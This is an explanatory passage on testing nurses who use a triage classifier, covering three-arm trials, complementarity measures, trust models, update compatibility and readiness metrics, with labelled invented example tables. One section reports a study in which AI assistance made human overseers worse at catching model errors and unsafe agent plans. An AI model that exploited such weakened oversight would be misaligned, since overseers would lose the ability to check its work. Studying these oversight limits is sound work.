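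A 20-hour course for 50 nurses takes 1,000 hours of staff time, which the hospital could otherwise spend labelling cases. I'd start with a short explanation of why classifiers fail, a notice to the ward whenever equipment, codes or patient groups change, and some practice on realistic cases. The practice should include wrong advice from the classifier, but the hospital should tell nurses how common errors are in normal use, so that they don't expect as many on the ward as they saw in training.

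It is unclear how long the effects of such lessons last. He and colleagues tested people in the same session as the lesson, so their results can't show what anyone would remember a month later. A hospital could retest its nurses after a few months and include failures that the lesson never mentioned. If the nurses catch only the failures that the lesson covered, they have learned a list of rules and will need a new list after the next distribution shift.

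## Testing the person and the model together

A nurse can remember everything she learned about the triage classifier and still make worse decisions with it than without it. The hospital has to test the final decisions to detect this, because monitoring the classifier only measures its accuracy, which is the same whether or not she follows its advice.

### A test with three arms

The test compares nurses working alone, the classifier working alone, and nurses working with the classifier's advice. It uses past patients whose diagnoses the hospital knows. As Liu and colleagues did, the hospital draws familiar and shifted cases separately, since one random sample might contain too few shifted cases to measure performance on them. It randomly chooses which patients each nurse judges with advice, and it mixes the order so that practice and tiredness don't favour one arm. For the classifier working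 alone, the hospital needs only its stored predictions.

To test the training as well, the hospital teaches a random half of the nurses beforehand and compares the two halves. None of the test patients should have appeared in the lessons.

The hospital then splits every result by whether the classifier's advice was right, even for nurses who never saw the advice. Otherwise it can't tell how the nurses would have done on those patients anyway. In this invented example, each arm covers the same 1,000 patients, and the shifted ones come from nursing homes:

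| Patients | Number | Nurses alone right | Classifier right | Nurses with classifier right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, advice right | 736 | 600 | 736 | 699 |
| Familiar, advice wrong | 64 | 40 | 0 | 22 |
| Shifted, advice right | 120 | 96 | 120 | 114 |
| Shifted, advice wrong | 80 | 54 | 0 | 28 |
| All familiar | 800 | 80.0% | 92.0% | 90.1% |
| All shifted | 200 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 71.0% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 79.0% | 85.6% | 86.3% |

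The classifier raises nurses' accuracy on average but lowers it for shifted patients. Across all patients, nurses are right 86.3% of the time with the classifier, compared with 79.0% alone and 85.6% for the classifier by itself. For shifted patients, their accuracy falls from 75% to 71%. Nurses treat the advice the same way for shifted and familiar patients, following about 95% of it when it is right and rejecting about 35% of it when it is wrong. By the earlier formula for team accuracy, these rates reduce accuracy for shifted patients because 40% of the advice about them is wrong, compared with 8% for familiar patients.

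The team shows complementary performance only on average across all patients. The classifier alone does better than the team on familiar patients, and the nurses alone do better on shifted ones. As in the earlier example, giving only the shifted patients to the nurses and leaving the rest to the classifier would result in 88.6% accuracy.

The team's lead over the classifier could also be due to chance. The nurses correct 50 of the classifier's errors and overrule it 43 times when it is right, a lead of 7 patients with a standard error of about √(50 + 43), or 9.6. The true uncertainty is larger than this because decisions by the same nurse tend to be similar. If each nurse judges m patients and her decisions have a correlation of ρ, then N decisions carry about as much information as N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 20 nurses, 50 patients each and a correlation of 0.05, 1,000 decisions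 are equivalent to about 290 independent ones. Recruiting more nurses therefore reduces the uncertainty more than giving each nurse more patients.

Adding cases with wrong advice would make the test more precise where it matters most, but nurses who see many errors may trust the classifier less than they would on the ward.

If the training works, trained nurses will reject more of the wrong advice about shifted patients without rejecting much more of the right advice. Suppose they reject 44 of the 80 wrong predictions and follow 108 of the 120 right ones. They would then be right for 76% of shifted patients, just above the rate for nurses alone. Asking nurses to predict the classifier's errors, as Stringham and colleagues did, can help explain a disappointing result, but it can't replace this comparison.

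### How teams compare with their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments, provides the main evidence on complementary performance. It measures differences by Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, −0.23 puts the average team at about the 41st percentile of its better member's scores.

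The combination beat the people alone by 0.46 when the people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in tasks where people made decisions, and greater gains in tasks where they created content.

These are averages, so they don't give the share of teams that beat their better member. They may also make teams look slightly worse than they are by comparison if researchers use the same data to identify the better member and to compare it with the team. Suppose a nurse and a classifier are each right 80% of the time, and the standard error of each measurement is 2 points. The higher of the two measured figures will average about 81.1%, so a team that is also right 80% of the time will seem about a point worse than its better member. A hospital can avoid this by using separate cases to decide which member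 is better.

An average can also hide differences between users. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which AI assistance unpredictably helped some readers and made others worse. A hospital should therefore look at how results vary from nurse to nurse, although it would need many decisions from each nurse to say much about any individual.

### When a gain is possible

A team can improve on its better member by choosing between their answers only if each is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give two quantities for this:

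opportunity = share of cases where the person is right and the model is wrong

risk = share of cases where the person is wrong and the model is right.

Someone who always picked the right answer when either member had it would beat the better member by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. In the invented test, the nurses working alone are right for 94 patients whom the classifier gets wrong, an opportunity of 9.4%. The reverse happens for 16% of patients, which is the risk. Perfect choices would therefore raise accuracy from the classifier's 85.6% to 95%. The nurses working with the classifier gained 0.7 of the possible 9.4 percentage points.

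Nobody can choose perfectly, so a gain also depends on how the person weighs the advice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analyze this in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* for a decision between two equally likely answers. They treat evidence as a collection of equally informative cues, such as a fever or a blood result. The nurse and the classifier each have some of the cues, and the overlap λ is the share of the classifier's cues that the nurse also has.

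The nurse and the classifier each add up the available cues into log-odds, ℓ_H for the nurse and ℓ_A for the classifier. The strengths of their evidence are τ_H and τ_A, and either alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A strength of 1 gives an accuracy of 76%.

A nurse who ignores the overlap decides by the sign of ℓ_H + β·ℓ_A. Here β is her trust, and a value of 1 gives the classifier's evidence full weight. Her accuracy is Φ(r), where

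r = (τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)).

The last term under the root is the penalty for counting shared evidence twice. If the classifier raises an alarm mostly because of a fever the nurse has already noticed, she takes the alarm as a second reason to worry, even though it is largely the same reason.

By comparing this accuracy with each member's own, Kong and colleagues find that the team is best when

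τ_H · (β + 2λ − 2)/β ≤ τ_A ≤ τ_H · (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ))/(4βλ).

When the lower limit is negative, even a classifier barely better than chance helps. For a nurse who is right 76% of the time alone, the formula gives these ranges for the classifier's own accuracy:

| Overlap | Team is best at full trust (β = 1) | Team is best at half trust (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% to 96% | 50% to 90% |
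| 30% | 50% to 86% | 50% to 83% |
| 50% | 50% to 82% | 50% to 80% |
| 90% | 74% to 77% | 71% to 77% |

The nurse and the classifier do best as a team only when the classifier's accuracy is within a certain range. Below that range the nurse does better alone, and above it the classifier does. If their information overlaps little, she can improve on a classifier much more accurate than she is, but with 90% overlap she can add almost nothing. When she trusts the classifier less, a weak one that repeats what she already knows does less harm, but a strong one outperforms the team at a lower accuracy.

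However, double-counting alone does little damage. At full trust, this nurse would do at most 1.3 points worse than when working alone, even with complete overlap. Larger losses must have another cause, such as giving the classifier more weight than its evidence warrants.

Distribution shift can be that cause, but the model leaves it out. The model assumes that the classifier's log-odds are correct and that the nurse knows how strong the classifier's evidence is. A nurse who allowed properly for the strength of that evidence and its overlap with their own would never do worse than either member alone. After a shift, the classifier may report strong evidence when it has hardly any, and the nurse may have no way to know.

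Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw an answer from one of two 2024 language models, and then answered again. Across 2,199 pairs of answers, the workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b reached 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the 78.7% that model scored alone.

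The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right raised the accuracy of teams using GPT-4o by 2.6 points, but not above that of GPT-4o alone. The same rule lowered the accuracy of teams using Llama by 1.4 points, probably because it didn't use the model's reasoning, which the workers could read. The researchers classified these teams by comparing accuracies directly, so the experiment doesn't test whether the formula's limits are correct.

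### Tests of complementarity in 2026

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants saw the two most likely answers from a language model, GPT-5-mini, on the questions where it was least confident. Their accuracy on 122 test questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question.

Assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it answered incorrectly. The smaller gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.213), though a larger study might have confirmed it. Most of the benefit therefore came from adopting the model's correct answers, which a hospital could get from the model alone.

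Several of the same researchers then worked with Shi on a larger study of tasks involved in overseeing AI systems, such as spotting unsafe plans or deceptive answers. It covered 3,957 questions and 416 people, with three people answering each question and the most common answer counted. One form of assistance showed people up to three candidate answers from the language model Sonnet, in random order. The other used Gemini to split each task into parts and answer the parts it was confident about.

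| Assistance | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Tasks split by Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

With assistance, overall accuracy hardly changed, but people became much worse at correcting the model. Before assistance, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of questions, so perfect choices between the two would have raised Sonnet's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The table's figures imply that assistance cut that 12.7% share to about 7%. When judging detailed plans for an AI agent, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with split tasks, while their accuracy on safe plans rose.

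Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the change. The drop on wrong answers seems to conflict with the small gain in the earlier study. The earlier questions may have been so hard that people got most of them wrong unaided, leaving fewer correct answers for wrong suggestions to change.

Collecting the person's and the model's answers independently preserves the chance to do better than either alone, but someone still has to choose between the answers. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and other settings. Even when they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that choosing by confidence raised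 accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, but the study was too small to confirm a gain of that size.

Choosing well requires knowing how the model's errors relate to the person's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* proves that if this relation is known, almost any new information in the model's forecast can improve a person's forecast. If the model's quality is uncertain, a simple weighted combination is sure to help only when

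γ < δ · v,

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.4 and v is 25%, γ must be below 0.1. A more accurate person has a smaller v, so the condition becomes harder to meet.

Human and model errors correlated at 0.96 on ForecastBench questions and at 0.22 on forecasts of social-science experiments. Asking the language model to reason differently from people made the correlation negative in only one of 12 trials.

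The paper's fitted combinations sometimes carried over to new topics in ForecastBench, and their results on the social-science experiments were also mixed. For experiments on immigration attitudes, their average squared error was about six times that of a combination fitted to the same topic, but for framing (how the wording of an issue affects opinion) it was only 2% higher. Each estimate rests on little data, because the 43 experiments were spread over ten topics. The combinations were also formulas, not people at work. Still, a hospital that uses familiar patients to decide how much weight to give its nurses and its classifier can't assume that the same weights suit nursing-home patients.

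### Why an update needs a new test

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that an update that improves a model's accuracy can make the user and model together less accurate. Users learn where the old model fails, and the new one may fail elsewhere.

Suppose a nurse has learned to assess nursing-home patients herself, with 75% accuracy, and to follow the classifier for everyone else. The hospital can choose between two updates that are equally accurate:

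| | Familiar patients right (of 800) | Nursing-home patients right (of 200) | Classifier alone | Nurse who keeps her rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 736 | 120 | 85.6% | 88.6% |
| Update that only fixes old errors | 736 | 148 | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Update that also makes new errors | 704 | 180 | 88.4% | 85.4% |

The update with new errors lowers her accuracy by 3.2 points because the errors affect patients she no longer checks. If she learns to follow the updated model for every patient, her accuracy reaches 88.4%, still slightly below where it started.

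Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update as

C = cases that both models get right / cases that the old model gets right.

The update that only fixes errors has a compatibility of 100%. If the other update is still right for 804 of the 856 patients the old classifier got right, its compatibility is 93.9%.

Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates in any of their three tasks. They therefore added a penalty for new errors to the training objective:

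total loss = Σ ℓ(h_new; x, y) + c · Σ 1[h_old(x) = y] · ℓ(h_new; x, y).

With c = 1, a mistake on a case the old model got right counts twice. A larger c makes the update more compatible but can reduce its accuracy, because avoiding new errors can mean leaving some old ones unfixed. Developers can train several versions with different values of c and choose among them.

A compatibility score doesn't show which cases the new errors occur in. If they all involved nursing-home patients, whom the nurse judges herself, they wouldn't harm her decisions. The score also has to be computed on recent local cases, because after a concept shift some of the old classifier's right answers become wrong, and an update trained to preserve them would repeat those errors.

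Before retesting the nurses, the hospital can compare the old and new classifiers' predictions, which requires no labels. Because there are only two possible labels, the predictions differ for exactly the patients on whom one classifier is right and the other wrong. Here there are 132 such patients, with 52 new errors and 80 corrected ones. The hospital can check their diagnoses first and include more of them in the new test.

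### Measures of readiness

Repeated tests need measures that the hospital can compare over time. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes a set of them, calculated from each user's answer before the advice, the advice itself, the final answer and the truth. Suppose the nurses in the invented test had recorded their own judgments first, with the same accuracy as when working alone, and had changed them only to agree with the classifier. The main measures would be:

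| Measure | What it counts | Familiar patients | Shifted patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team gain over the person | Final accuracy minus initial accuracy | +10.1 points | −4.0 points |
| Team gain over the model | Final accuracy minus the model's accuracy | −1.9 points | +11.0 points |
| Regret | Accuracy lost compared with perfect choices between the two | 6.9 points | 16.0 points |
| Accept-on-wrong | Wrong advice that users follow | 66% | 65% |
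| Reliance slope | Share of right advice followed minus share of wrong advice followed | 29 points | 30 points |
| AI-help | Initial errors that users correct | 12.4% of patients | 9.0% of patients |
| AI-harm | Right initial answers that become wrong | 2.3% of patients | 13.0% of patients |

Accept-on-wrong and the reliance slope are almost the same in both groups, so a hospital that tracked only these would miss the harm to shifted patients. Team gain over the person and AI-harm both show it. Regret is also higher for shifted patients, but it counts both bad advice that nurses followed and good advice that they ignored.

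The reliance slope needs a baseline as well. Nurses who never saw the advice would agree with it for 81% of patients when it was right and 35% when it was wrong, a slope of 47 points. Seeing the advice lowered the slope to 30 points. Lee treats a higher slope as better calibration. But without the nurses-alone arm, a hospital might credit its training for a slope that comes from the nurses' own skill.

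The nurses-alone arm also helps measure AI-harm, because the formula counts every change from a right answer to a wrong one, whatever the cause, and some nurses would change their minds on a second look without any advice. Recording an answer first may alter how nurses use the advice, so the test should follow the same routine as the ward.

One of the proposed measures, the calibration gap, can reward overconfidence. Lee defines it as the average distance between a user's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A nurse who is right 80% of the time and always says 80% has a gap of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. If she claimed to be certain every time, her gap would fall to 0.20. The Brier score removes this incentive by squaring the distances. She would score 0.16 for saying 80% and 0.20 for claiming certainty, and lower is better.

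Lee also proposes measures of retention (the change in a result between sessions) and transfer (the change between tasks or versions of a model). Both use absolute differences, so a 15-point improvement and a 15-point decline get the same score. A small difference can also mean that a bad habit has lasted, since a nurse who follows 65% of the wrong advice in every session has perfect retention.

The framework is a proposal, and it includes no data on whether any of these measures predicts how well a team will do in use. A hospital could begin to test this by recording the measures before release and comparing them with the errors its nurses later make on the ward.
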